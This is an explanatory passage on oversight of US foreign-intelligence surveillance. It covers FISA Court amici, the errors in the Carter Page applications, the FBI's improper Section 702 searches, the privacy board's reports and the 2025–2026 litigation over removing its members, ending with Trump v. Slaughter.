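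In a 2022 case, the Court had a better reason to do without an amicus. A company whose name is still secret argued that the government could not order it to help with some Section 702 surveillance because it was not the kind of communications provider the law covered. The *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* explained that the company's own lawyers already opposed the government and that 30 days left too little time for an amicus.

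The company won, and the Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. One case can't prove that real opponents do better than amici, but the company knew its own technology, wanted to win and could have appealed if it had lost. An amicus may also want to win, but usually lacks the other two advantages.

### Cases in which amici took part

Amici have sometimes helped to narrow what the government could do. In 2021 the FBI wanted to search the property of foreign targets with a technique it had never used under FISA. The Court told the amici and the government to address four questions, including whether the FBI had probable cause to connect the property with the targets and whether its proposed warrants were specific enough. Both sides filed briefs and argued before the judge.

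The Court approved the searches but limited the information the FBI could take. Without those limits, it could not have found probable cause connecting the property to the targets. It also ordered the FBI to destroy data belonging to anyone else and to report that it had done so, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

In another case, the government changed its proposal for a "highly sensitive technique" that the NSA wanted to use under Section 702. The amicus was Laura Donohue, the law professor who had criticized the legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk. In February 2022 the Court extended its review so that she and the government could submit more arguments. In March the government amended its targeting and minimization procedures to address concerns she and the Court had raised, and the Court approved the technique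 in April. Most of the Court's analysis remains classified, so outsiders can't separate her influence from the judge's or tell how much the changes restricted the NSA.

In other cases the government got what it asked for. In March 2020 Judge Rosemary Collyer heard from amici, adopted a new interpretation of the "facilities" that the FBI could monitor, and granted the application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In September 2024 amici briefed two questions about that year's surveillance law. On one, the Court held that the law's general ban on FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime did not cover data from older certifications, according to ODNI (2025). The ruling made little practical difference, because the FBI's new procedures already banned such searches in all the data. The Court also approved the NSA's rules for using Section 702 data to vet foreign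 travelers.

After reviewing the first five years, Patel and Koreh judged the record "mixed at best". The courts had rejected most of the amici's legal arguments. They had usually required changes only when overwhelming evidence showed that an agency was breaking the rules, and most of those changes were modest. But the amici had forced judges to answer civil liberties arguments in writing, and the public could read some of those answers.

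How often the government wins is an imperfect measure of an amicus's usefulness, because the government's position may be correct. In early 2025, two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, reviewed the government's revisions to its Section 702 procedures and told the Court that they saw no statutory problem, and the judge agreed. They also served in a case about a new certification for collecting intelligence on the international drug trade. The judge in that case ruled in February that parts of the government's rules for searching and sharing the data violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

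The drug certification was unusually broad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that its targets did not need a connection to a foreign government or terrorist group. The judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, and some could concern Americans. ODNI (2025) published the February ruling in August, along with an April ruling in which the Court approved the certification after the government amended it. How much the amici contributed to the February ruling is uncertain, but the Court made the government change its procedures before it could use them.

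In several of these cases the judge wrote the questions for the amici to answer. This saves time and keeps the argument focused on what the judge needs to decide, but the amici then spend most of their effort on problems the judge has already noticed.

### The January 2025 denial

The Court went further in January 2025 and denied an FBI application outright. The FBI wanted to use a classified surveillance technique under the part of FISA that governs ordinary wiretaps. The request raised novel or significant legal questions, so the Court appointed an amicus. It ruled that the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that "each of the facilities or places" it wanted to monitor was being used, or was about to be used, by a foreign power or its agent. In July, ODNI (2025) released a redacted version of the opinion that made the legal analysis public but kept the technique secret.

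The word "each" means the government must show that a foreign agent uses every place it wants to monitor. If it asks to watch ten accounts and has evidence about only nine, it has not met the requirement for the tenth. The test limits collection that would reach other people's communications along with the target's.

ODNI's announcement doesn't describe the amicus's arguments, so the Court might have reached the same result without an amicus. It is also unclear how the decision fits with Collyer's in 2020, which reached the opposite result under the same part of the law. The judges may have read "facilities" differently, or the FBI may have had weaker evidence the second time.

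Still, this is better evidence of independence than any approval rate, because the Court rejected the government's position on a new technique and accepted the risk of an appeal. The official statistics would give the decision no more weight than a routine wiretap request that the government dropped.

The Court had an amicus in this case because the technique raised a new question of law, which most wiretap applications don't. If an agent asks for an ordinary wiretap and leaves out evidence that the suspect is innocent, the law doesn't require the judge to appoint anyone to read the application from the suspect's side.

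## 2016 to 2024: errors in wiretap applications, improper FBI searches and a board short of members

The best-documented omissions of this kind are in the applications to surveil Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. The FBI suspected him of helping Russia influence the election. One judge approved the first application in October 2016, and three others approved renewals in January, April and June 2017, so the surveillance lasted about eleven months. The government never charged Page with a crime, so he had no trial at which a defense lawyer could have asked for the evidence behind the orders.

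### Seventeen errors in four applications

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, uncovered most of what went wrong. An inspector general works inside a department but investigates it independently and reports to both Congress and the department's head. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses for the *Review of Four FISA Applications* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2019). They identified seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

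Several of the errors involved Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. In August 2016 government lawyers had thought the evidence against Page too thin for an application. The investigators received Steele's reports on September 19 and revived the request the same day. The reports alleged that Page was an intermediary in a conspiracy between Russia and the campaign. The FBI had nothing to corroborate the specific allegations against him, but it told the Court that Steele's earlier work had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who handled Steele would have rejected that description. Most of the earlier work had no corroboration, and prosecutors had never used it in court. FBI rules required the investigators to check the statement with the agent, and they did not.

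The first application also left out facts in Page's favor. He had told an FBI informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager for whom he was supposedly acting as go-between. When the FBI later interviewed Steele's main source, the source contradicted key parts of the reports. In the last two applications, the FBI told the Court only that the source had been "truthful and cooperative", which gave the impression that the interview had supported Steele.

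The most troubling omission was that Page had been an approved "operational contact" of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI cited his contacts with the same officer as evidence against him. The Justice Department lawyer who drafted the first application had asked the case agent whether Page had ever had such a relationship. The agent replied that it was "dated" and outside the scope of the case. In June 2017 the FBI supervisor who was to swear to the final application asked again. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, inserted the words "not a source" into an email from the other agency and forwarded it to the supervisor. Clinesmith pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge in 2020.

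Officials had asked the right question twice, and each time an FBI employee gave them a wrong answer. More senior people read the first Page application than read a typical one, but they all relied on what the case agents had chosen to pass on. Extra review adds little protection when every reviewer depends on the same few people for the facts.

Horowitz found no documentary evidence or testimony that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, or that the case agents had intended to mislead anyone. He also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. Some agents said they had not considered the missing facts significant. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General objected that the agents may have substituted their own judgment for the Court's.

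He found the errors by comparing the applications with the FBI's own files, which none of the four judges could do. But he could not compel testimony from people outside the government, and two witnesses declined to speak to him. He spent this much effort on the case because it had become a national controversy. An equally faulty application against an unknown person would probably never have received such a review.

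### The Court's response

On December 17, 2019, eight days after the review came out, Presiding Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate. The Court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, as amicus. He advised that the FBI's proposed reforms were on the right track but insufficient.

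In March 2020, Judge James Boasberg, Collyer's successor, found "little doubt that the government breached its duty of candor" in his ruling for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2020). From then on, the Justice Department lawyer on each application had to state that the application fairly reflected all information that might call its facts or conclusions into question. An FBI official had to attest that the bureau had given the lawyers all such information. Boasberg also barred anyone under disciplinary or criminal review over FISA applications from working on new ones, and he set deadlines for reports on the reforms.

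Kris had suggested that field agents, rather than supervisors at headquarters, should swear to applications because they know a case first-hand. The government agreed and made the change in July 2021. He also recommended unpredictable checks for facts that agents had left out, because he thought agents would take more care if any case might be reviewed. In May 2020, Justice Department lawyers began such checks on a sample of applications.

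Boasberg was skeptical of some of the FBI's ideas. The bureau had revised the form agents use to request a wiretap, but he could not see how the new questions would draw out facts unhelpful to an application, since they did little more than remind agents to provide them. He told the government to study whether the form worked and report back. His order did not give the Court access to FBI case files, so it would still rely on the executive branch to learn whether applications were accurate. He acknowledged limits on his authority, citing the 2002 decision in which the Court of Review overturned the judges' rules for meetings inside the Justice Department.

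By the time of this ruling, the government had conceded that the last two Page applications were unlawful and had promised to sequester the information it had collected under all four. The surveillance had ended more than two years earlier.

### Twenty-nine more applications

Horowitz next examined whether the Page applications were typical. The FBI's accuracy rules, adopted in 2001, are called the Woods Procedures. They require an agent to keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim in an application, and a supervisor to confirm that the file is complete. If a claim came from an informant, the document only has to show that the informant made it, not that it is true.

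His auditors visited eight FBI field offices and compared 29 applications to surveil Americans with their Woods files. The Court had approved all 29 between October 2014 and September 2019. The auditors didn't choose the applications at random, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the roughly 3,400 applications of those years.

The FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29 applications, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all had apparent errors or claims without adequate support. The auditors counted an average of about 20 such issues per application and about 65 in the worst one. Horowitz published these preliminary results in March 2020, and the Court ordered the government to assess how serious the errors were.

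The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final counts. The Justice Department admitted 209 errors in 27 of the applications and considered four of the errors material, meaning relevant to whether the Court should find probable cause. The Department concluded that none of the 209 had affected the outcome. The Woods files lacked proper support for another 209 statements, although the FBI found that support elsewhere. At least 183 Woods files were missing or incomplete when the FBI checked its records for more than 7,000 applications.

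In one material error, the FBI told the Court that a person had expressed support for an organization without saying that he had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from the police. Another application described a target as a supporter of a particular group when the file showed support for a cause.

The FBI replied that most of the mistakes were minor. It had reviewed about 2,651 factual claims in the first 14 applications and found problems with 64, of which it considered one material. An article in Lawfare likewise described the faults as mostly technical mistakes that had not affected any surveillance decision. The FBI's reply is partly convincing, since 42 of the 205 errors that the department considered immaterial were wrong dates and 38 were typographical, such as "will be ready" in place of "I'll be ready". The Page applications, which left out evidence, were much worse.

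But more than half of the immaterial errors were neither dates nor typing mistakes. One application said that a target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, when the file named a country on a different continent. The department also judged the importance of its own errors, and Horowitz took no position on those judgments. Most important, the auditors did not look for facts that agents had left out, which was the main problem in the Page case. Their results show that the FBI was often careless with what it told the Court, but not how often it withheld information.

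The auditors read 34 earlier internal reviews, in which FBI and Justice Department lawyers had found about 390 problems in total and judged none of them material. In November 2020 the government told the Court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods files, but it did not say how many of them the field offices had just had to rebuild. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that this information was too imprecise for the Court to judge how well the FBI had followed its own rules.

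### Searching Section 702 data for Americans

The FBI and other agencies also search Section 702 data for messages between Americans and foreign targets. Neither the collection nor these US-person queries require a warrant, so critics call the queries "backdoor searches". The government answers that it collected the messages lawfully and that searching them resembles looking through its own files.

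The FBI receives only a small part of this data, from about 3 percent of targets in 2022. But its agents also investigate ordinary crimes, and for years their software searched Section 702 data together with other FBI records unless they chose to exclude it. The rules required searches to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Agents broke this rule if they searched a name out of curiosity, or to vet someone without any particular suspicion.

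### The NSA's "lack of candor"

The first major dispute of these years involved the NSA. Since 2011 the agency's rules had banned US-person queries of upstream data, which is collected from the internet's main lines, because the data included many Americans' messages that had nothing to do with a target. On October 24, 2016, two days before Judge Collyer had to rule on the yearly certifications, the government told the Court that NSA analysts had been making these banned queries much more often than it had disclosed.

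The NSA's inspector general and compliance office had found the violations, but nobody mentioned their reviews at a hearing Collyer held on October 4. In the opinion that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued in April 2017, she attributed this silence to an institutional "lack of candor" and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". The government's public account, ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, describes the searches as inadvertent. That may be right, since some NSA systems searched the upstream data automatically unless an analyst opted out. But Collyer's complaint was that the agency had known of the reviews and had not told her.

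She declined to approve the certifications on time and extended her review to January 31, 2017. In January the NSA still could not identify all the systems that analysts might have used. The government asked for a delay until May 26, but she extended the review only to April 28. The previous year's certifications stayed in force during the delays, so collection continued.

The government then went further than better training. It stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's address, which were the source of the most troublesome data, and agreed to destroy the upstream messages it had gathered under the old method. Collyer approved the changes on April 26. Because the remaining upstream messages all involved a target, she also let analysts make US-person queries of them under the NSA's ordinary rules.

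Her refusal to approve the program on the usual schedule thus helped to end a type of collection that had worried the Board in 2014. The delay and her questions put pressure on the NSA, which could not show that its analysts would obey the rules for the data. The agency gave up the most problematic part without the Court having to order a shutdown.

### The refusal of 2018

In January 2018 Congress extended Section 702 for six years and required the agencies to record each US-person query term. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. The FBI proposed to satisfy the record-keeping rule with its existing log, which listed every search term without noting which ones concerned Americans.

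The FBI ran about 3.1 million queries on one of its systems in 2017. An auditor who wanted to check a hundred searches for Americans would first have to work out which of the millions of names and numbers in the FBI's log belonged to Americans, and nobody could tell her how many there were.

Boasberg appointed three amici and heard their objections. In October 2018 he ruled that the FBI's log did not meet the new requirement. He also found that the FBI's search rules were acceptable as written, but that the way agents applied them violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. In March 2017, for example, the FBI had searched for more than 70,000 identifiers of people with access to its buildings and computer systems, against the advice of its own lawyers. Boasberg suggested a remedy that the amici had proposed, which was to have agents write down why they expected a search for an American to produce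 intelligence or evidence of a crime.

The government appealed instead. It argued that the statute required a record of each search, which the FBI already kept, and that Boasberg had in effect added the word "separate" to the law. In July 2019, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review rejected this argument in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*. The judges reasoned that a record preserves knowledge and that the FBI's log did not preserve the one fact Congress had asked for. But they required agents to identify Americans only as far as was reasonably feasible. They declined to decide whether the FBI's searches had violated the Fourth Amendment, because the FBI had to rewrite its rules anyway.

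The FBI then accepted most of what Boasberg wanted. Its new rules required a record of each US-person query and a written statement of facts before an agent read the contents of any results. Boasberg approved the rules in September 2019, according to Georgetown Law's collection of surveillance rulings. The amici had thus helped change a major program. But the Court of Review had suspended Boasberg's order during the appeal, so the FBI did not have to change its searches for almost a year after he found them unlawful. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2019) made the dispute public in October 2019.

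### About 278,000 improper searches

The written justifications did not solve the problem quickly. In November 2020 Boasberg noted apparently widespread violations of the search rules but still approved the program for another year. In April 2022 his colleague Rudolph Contreras reviewed a much larger number, about 278,000 improper FBI searches of FISA data, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. The public learned of this only in May 2023, when the government released a redacted version of his opinion.

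The opinion describes searches for people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and crime victims. An analyst also ran a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the ground that foreigners might be trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the identifiers had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities.

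The 278,000 figure counts searches, not people, and many of the searches returned nothing. An agent who entered thousands of names at once could add thousands of violations to the count in a few minutes. But batch searches were also part of the problem, because they let an agent look for thousands of Americans without considering the reasons for searching for each one.

Contreras called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" and warned that the Court might have to reduce the number of agents with access to the data, but he approved the certifications.

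### Why the Court kept renewing the program

The judges considered how the agencies behaved as well as what their rules said. Collyer said so explicitly in her opinion, and Boasberg refused to approve the FBI's rules in 2018 because of the bureau's conduct. Still, several features of the yearly review favored renewal.

FISA let a judge demand changes to a faulty part of the program while leaving the rest in place. The FBI's searches could be unlawful even if the NSA's collection of a foreign terrorist's email was lawful. Rejecting the certifications as a whole would have deprived every agency of the data because of the FBI's searches, and the Court still had no independent way to judge how much harm that would do.

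The government also presented a new remedy each year. In 2019 the remedy was the written justification. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The violations that Contreras reviewed in 2022 mostly came from before these changes, and he had to decide whether the program would comply after them. It is fair to let an agency try a remedy before punishing it for older mistakes. But violations take a year or more to find and report, so an agency that keeps revising its rules can always say that the evidence against it is out of date.

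Contreras had named a narrower penalty, cutting the number of FBI agents with access, which would not have affected the NSA's collection. The Court had known of serious problems since at least 2018. By 2022 it had a good case for imposing that limit rather than only warning that it might, and by waiting it deferred to the government on the remedy.

The later figures suggest that the FBI's compliance improved after the wait. By the government's revised count, the FBI made just under 3 million US-person queries in the year to November 2021, including about 1.9 million in a single investigation of foreign hackers. It made 119,383 the next year and 57,094 the year after. An internal FBI audit found 82 percent compliance with the search rules before the 2021 changes and 96 percent afterward. In April 2023 Contreras wrote that the FBI seemed to be "doing a better job", though he also described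 improper searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge.

The software change was probably the most important, because it prevented searches that agents had never meant to make. The Court had seen the same design flaw at the NSA in 2017, when Collyer remarked that an "opt-in" would have been more conducive to compliance. The FBI kept its opt-out setting for another four years.

All these measurements came from the FBI and the Justice Department. Justice Department reviewers also found most of the violations by examining FBI search records, which the Court could not do itself. The 2018 fight over record-keeping mattered because reviewers can check searches for Americans only if the records show which searches those were.

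### The Board loses its quorum

The Board had raised concerns about US-person queries in 2014, but it could not pursue them for much of this period. Its chairman, David Medine, left in July 2016. Other members left when their terms ended or they took other jobs, and in January 2017 the Board fell below the three members it needs for a quorum. By mid-2017, only Elisebeth Collins remained. The staff could continue some existing work, but the Board could not open new reviews or issue reports with recommendations.

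Congress therefore debated the 2018 extension of Section 702 without new findings from the one independent body that had studied the whole program. The extension law did let the remaining members hire staff when the Board had no chairman. The Senate restored the quorum in October 2018 by confirming Adam Klein as chairman and two other members, and filled the last two seats in June 2019. The Board lost its quorum again in 2021 and regained it in February 2022. These gaps arose without anyone dismissing a member, because the White House and the Senate were slow to fill seats.

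### One hundred million dollars for phone records

In February 2020 the Board reported on the smaller phone-records program that had replaced bulk collection in 2015, and its members again asked what the program had achieved. The NSA had spent about $100 million on it from 2015 to 2019 and had written 15 intelligence reports based on the records. Eleven repeated information the FBI already had, and two contained information the FBI had obtained by other means. One of the remaining two led to a person being looked into by the FBI, which then decided to take no further action. The other led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

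The Board found no sign that anyone had deliberately misused the records. The NSA had already suspended the program in 2019, before the Board reported, because of technical problems and its low value. But the Trump administration was still asking Congress to make the legal authority permanent, and the report gave lawmakers figures for the program's cost and results. The authority expired in March 2020.

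### The dispute over XKEYSCORE

The Board's review of XKEYSCORE had no such public result. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching internet data, in 2013. The NSA uses it under an executive order on intelligence gathering abroad, and the FISA Court does not approve activities under that order. The Board was therefore the only independent body outside Congress examining the system closely.

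The Board completed a classified report in December 2020. Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member, voted against it. In a statement that the government partly declassified in June 2021, he complained that his colleagues had mostly described the system, and he compared their work to a book report. According to him, the Board had not properly investigated hundreds of compliance incidents in 2019, had not pressed the NSA over its thin legal analysis, and had ignored how the agency might apply artificial intelligence to the data. He also objected that the Board had made no effort to publish a version of the report. The NSA said it had conducted appropriate legal reviews.

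Readers in 2021 could see a member's criticism of the report but not the report, so they could not judge who was right. The Board's published phone-records reports of 2014 and 2020 had let outsiders check its reasoning against the facts. This time, LeBlanc's vote was almost the only evidence that the members had disagreed about anything important. The episode also suggests that access to files is not enough for effective oversight, since the Board had years of access to the NSA for this review and a member still believed that it had failed to ask basic questions.

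### The 2023 report

Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023. That September the Board published a new report with 19 recommendations. All five members considered the program valuable and wanted Congress to renew it, but they split three to two over US-person queries.

The majority (Chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and LeBlanc) recommended requiring the FISA Court's approval before anyone read the results of a US-person query. For an intelligence search, the government would have to persuade a judge that the query was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, the same standard that agents already applied on their own. A search for evidence of a crime would require probable cause. The majority proposed exceptions for emergencies and for people who consented, such as hacking victims.

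The three members argued that the FBI's record showed why agents should not approve their own searches. They also thought the government had offered little evidence that US-person queries were especially useful. Most of its good examples involved warning victims of foreign hacking, and those victims could often consent to a search.

Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, the two Republican members, refused to join the report. They argued that the government had collected the messages lawfully and that the courts had not required a warrant to search them. They warned that an agent following an urgent lead might not yet know enough to convince a judge, and so might miss a message that would have revealed a plot. In their view, requiring court approval would in effect destroy the part of the program that protected Americans at home. They also thought the majority gave the FBI too little credit for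 its recent improvement, and they preferred stricter internal controls and real penalties for abuse. The Biden White House also opposed requiring court approval, calling it operationally unworkable.

The volume of searches gives the dissenters some support. The Court handles a few hundred ordinary applications a year, while the FBI made 57,094 US-person queries in the year to November 2023. But under the majority's plan, agents could still run queries without approval and would need it only to read the results. The FBI had estimated that its agents opened the contents after fewer than 2 percent of these queries. At the 2023 volume, that would mean about a thousand requests a year before any exceptions, a heavy but not impossible load for eleven part-time judges.

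The dissenters' argument about urgent leads is harder to answer. An emergency exception covers a threat that agents have already recognized, but a routine search may be how they first recognize it. The majority could reply that the government was free to show the Board such cases and produced few. The Board applied the same test to the phone program in 2014.

### What Congress did in 2024

After a short extension, the House voted in April 2024 on an amendment to require a warrant for most US-person queries. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The Senate rejected a narrower version, 50 to 42. President Biden signed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act on April 20.

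The act turned many of the FBI's new internal rules into law. Agents now needed a supervisor or lawyer to approve US-person queries, and the FBI's deputy director had to approve certain searches for information about elected officials. The Justice Department had to audit every US-person query by the FBI. Congress also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. It permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice the NSA had abandoned in 2017. These measures were close to what the dissenters had wanted, strengthening checks inside the executive branch without giving the Court control over individual searches.

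Other provisions responded to the Page case. Applications to surveil Americans had to include sworn statements about their accuracy, and the government could no longer rely on political opposition research unless it told the Court what the material was and corroborated it. The act also expanded the role of amici in the yearly review.

Congress gave the agencies more power in some respects. It widened the definition of a communications provider, so the company that had persuaded the Court in 2022 that it was outside Section 702 lost the benefit of that ruling. The new definition covered almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, apart from listed exceptions such as hotels and restaurants. Congress also allowed the agencies to use Section 702 to gather intelligence on the international drug trade and to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United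 States.

The act extended Section 702 for only two years, a concession to House members who had wanted the warrant requirement. Congress would have to return to that question in 2026. If the Board kept its members, it would have time before then to examine how the new rules worked.

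## 2025 to 2026: the removal of board members and the court rulings on it

In January 2025 the Board had three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin (the chair), Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, and one Republican, Beth Williams. On January 21, the day after President Trump returned to office, Trent Morse of the White House personnel office emailed the three Democrats, asking them to resign within two days or lose their positions. He gave no reason, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

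LeBlanc and Felten did not resign, and they kept working until January 27, when the agency locked them out of their email accounts. Later that day Morse wrote in an email that their positions had ended at 5:01 p.m. on January 23. LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, and Morse replied that the email was the order. According to the two men, Williams told the staff to stay late on January 23 to carry out the removals, and on January 27 told them to cut off the members' access. The government objected that this account was hearsay but did not otherwise dispute it.

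Trump had nominated both LeBlanc and Felten during his first term. Franklin's extended term ended on January 29, so she would have left without being dismissed. Because one seat was already empty, her departure alone would have left the Board with three members, exactly a quorum. Removing LeBlanc and Felten left it with one. At the time, they were working on a report on facial recognition in airport security, the Board's required half-yearly report to Congress, and a new study of Section 702.

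Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over removals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. LeBlanc and Felten filed their suit on February 24. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, their complaint alleged that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals was to deny the Board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The dismissals did leave the Board without a quorum, but their purpose is harder to establish because the White House never explained them and new presidents like to have their own people in office. Still, Trump kept the one Republican, and four months later the court had seen no sign that he was trying to fill the empty seats.

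### Judge Walton rules for the members

The case went to Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone program in 2009 as a FISA Court judge. He had to decide whether Congress had limited the president's power to remove Board members and, if it had, whether the Constitution allowed the limit.

Under the precedents that bound Walton, Congress could limit removal either by putting an explicit clause in the statute or by giving an agency a structure and function that were "operationally incompatible" with removal at will. Walton found no explicit clause. The members' lawyers relied on the provision that each member "shall serve a term of six years", but since 1897 the Supreme Court had treated a fixed term as a limit on an official's time in office, not a guarantee of serving that long. The word "independent" did not help them either, since it can mean that an agency belongs to no other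 department. Walton gave most weight to Congress's decision to rewrite the whole statute in 2007 without adding any protection against removal.

He inferred the limit from the Board's structure and function instead. In 2023 an appeals court had held that the president could dismiss members of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures. The Conference has up to 101 members, about half of them government employees, who serve three-year terms. The Board, by contrast, has five members, chosen for their expertise. They can't hold other federal jobs, no more than three can come from one party, and their terms are longer than a president's. They work for Congress as well as the executive branch. For example, they must tell Congress which of their recommendations agencies have declined to follow.

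Walton saw from the Board's 2014 and 2023 reports that its members often have to criticize the executive branch. He concluded that if the president could dismiss them at will, the Board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The 2007 redesign supported this reading, because Congress had deleted the sentence saying that members served at the president's pleasure.

The government raised two good objections. The first was that the president may remove inspectors general, who also oversee agencies. Walton replied that the law puts inspectors general under the general supervision of their agency heads, whereas Congress had ended the president's supervision of the Board. The second was that if the statute's silence on removal protected members, it might protect them more strongly than an explicit clause, which at least lets a president dismiss someone for misconduct.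 Walton answered that a court could read the same exception into the Board's statute, and he included it in his order.

Walton then turned to the Constitution. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. Later decisions confined that ruling to expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power. Walton thought the Board easily met that description, since it cannot make rules, decide cases or command anyone. On May 21, 2025, he declared the removals unlawful and ordered the agency, Williams and Morse to treat the two men as members. His order did not name the president, a common way to avoid commanding him directly.

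### The appeals court suspends the ruling

Walton's order lasted just under six weeks. On July 1, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit suspended it while the government appealed. They held that a statute must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit the president's power of removal, and the Board's statute had none. The Supreme Court had occasionally inferred a limit without such language, but only for officials who decide cases. In 1958, it protected members of the War Claims Commission, which ruled on compensation claims from the Second World War. The exception exists because someone who acts as a judge has to be free of pressure from the president. The Board studies what the executive branch does and gives advice, but it does not decide cases.

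The Board's lack of power helped the removed members argue that a limit on removal would be constitutional, because the president would give up little authority to people who can't command anyone. But it weakened their argument that such a limit existed. It made the Board look less like a court, which gave the appeals judges less reason to infer a limit that Congress had not written down.

The appeals court had the stronger argument on the statute. Walton had conceded that the text contained no limit on removal, and the members could cite no recent Supreme Court decision that inferred one for an advisory body. The judges' treatment of the harm to each side is less convincing. In May 2025 the Supreme Court had barred dismissed members of two agencies that decide disputes from serving while their cases continued, because it saw a greater risk in letting a removed officer go on "exercising the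 executive power". The appeals judges saw "no reason" to weigh the harms differently for the Board, although they had just distinguished it from such agencies and had named no executive power that LeBlanc or Felten would use.

The July order concluded that the government would probably win, but it did not end the case. On July 18 the full appeals court refused to reconsider the order. In August the Justice Department called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created a removal restriction in the 2007 rewrite, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Twenty states and the Arizona legislature supported the government. A brief published by the Brennan Center countered that removal at will was inconsistent with Congress's decision to insulate the Board from presidential control.

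Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that on October 1 the D.C. Circuit took the appeal over the board firings off its calendar until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the FTC.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute, unlike the Board's, explicitly allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump had alleged none of these. Because Congress's meaning was clear, the justices had to decide whether it could limit the president in this way at all.

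On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts began the majority opinion with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. No president can do that work alone, so other officials use the power on his behalf. Roberts reasoned that the president can't be responsible for those officials unless he can remove them. The first Congress accepted this view in 1789 when it set up the first departments, and the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1926 in a case about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

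Roberts still had to show that the FTC uses executive power. It writes rules with the force of law, decides complaints against businesses, and sues companies for penalties that have reached billions of dollars. In *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, the justices had called such duties "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and had concluded that the commissioners answered to Congress and the courts. Roberts found that later decisions had left these labels without meaning. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor* except for its observation that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not be subject to the president's removal power.

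Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She saw no evidence that the people who drafted and ratified the Constitution had adopted a general rule of removal at will. She also thought Congress's long practice deserved significant weight, since the president can remove the leaders of dozens of agencies only for cause. Roberts answered that popularity does not make a practice constitutional. The law review essay *A President Unbound* describes the decision as adopting the "unitary executive theory", a broad view of presidential power that Roberts and other young lawyers in the Reagan administration developed. According to the essay, Chief Justice William Rehnquist had explicitly rejected that theory in 1988.

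### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The majority left open a possible exception for institutions whose work was traditionally done outside the executive branch. Its example was the Federal Reserve, to the extent that it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks influenced monetary policy, and presidents never fully controlled them.

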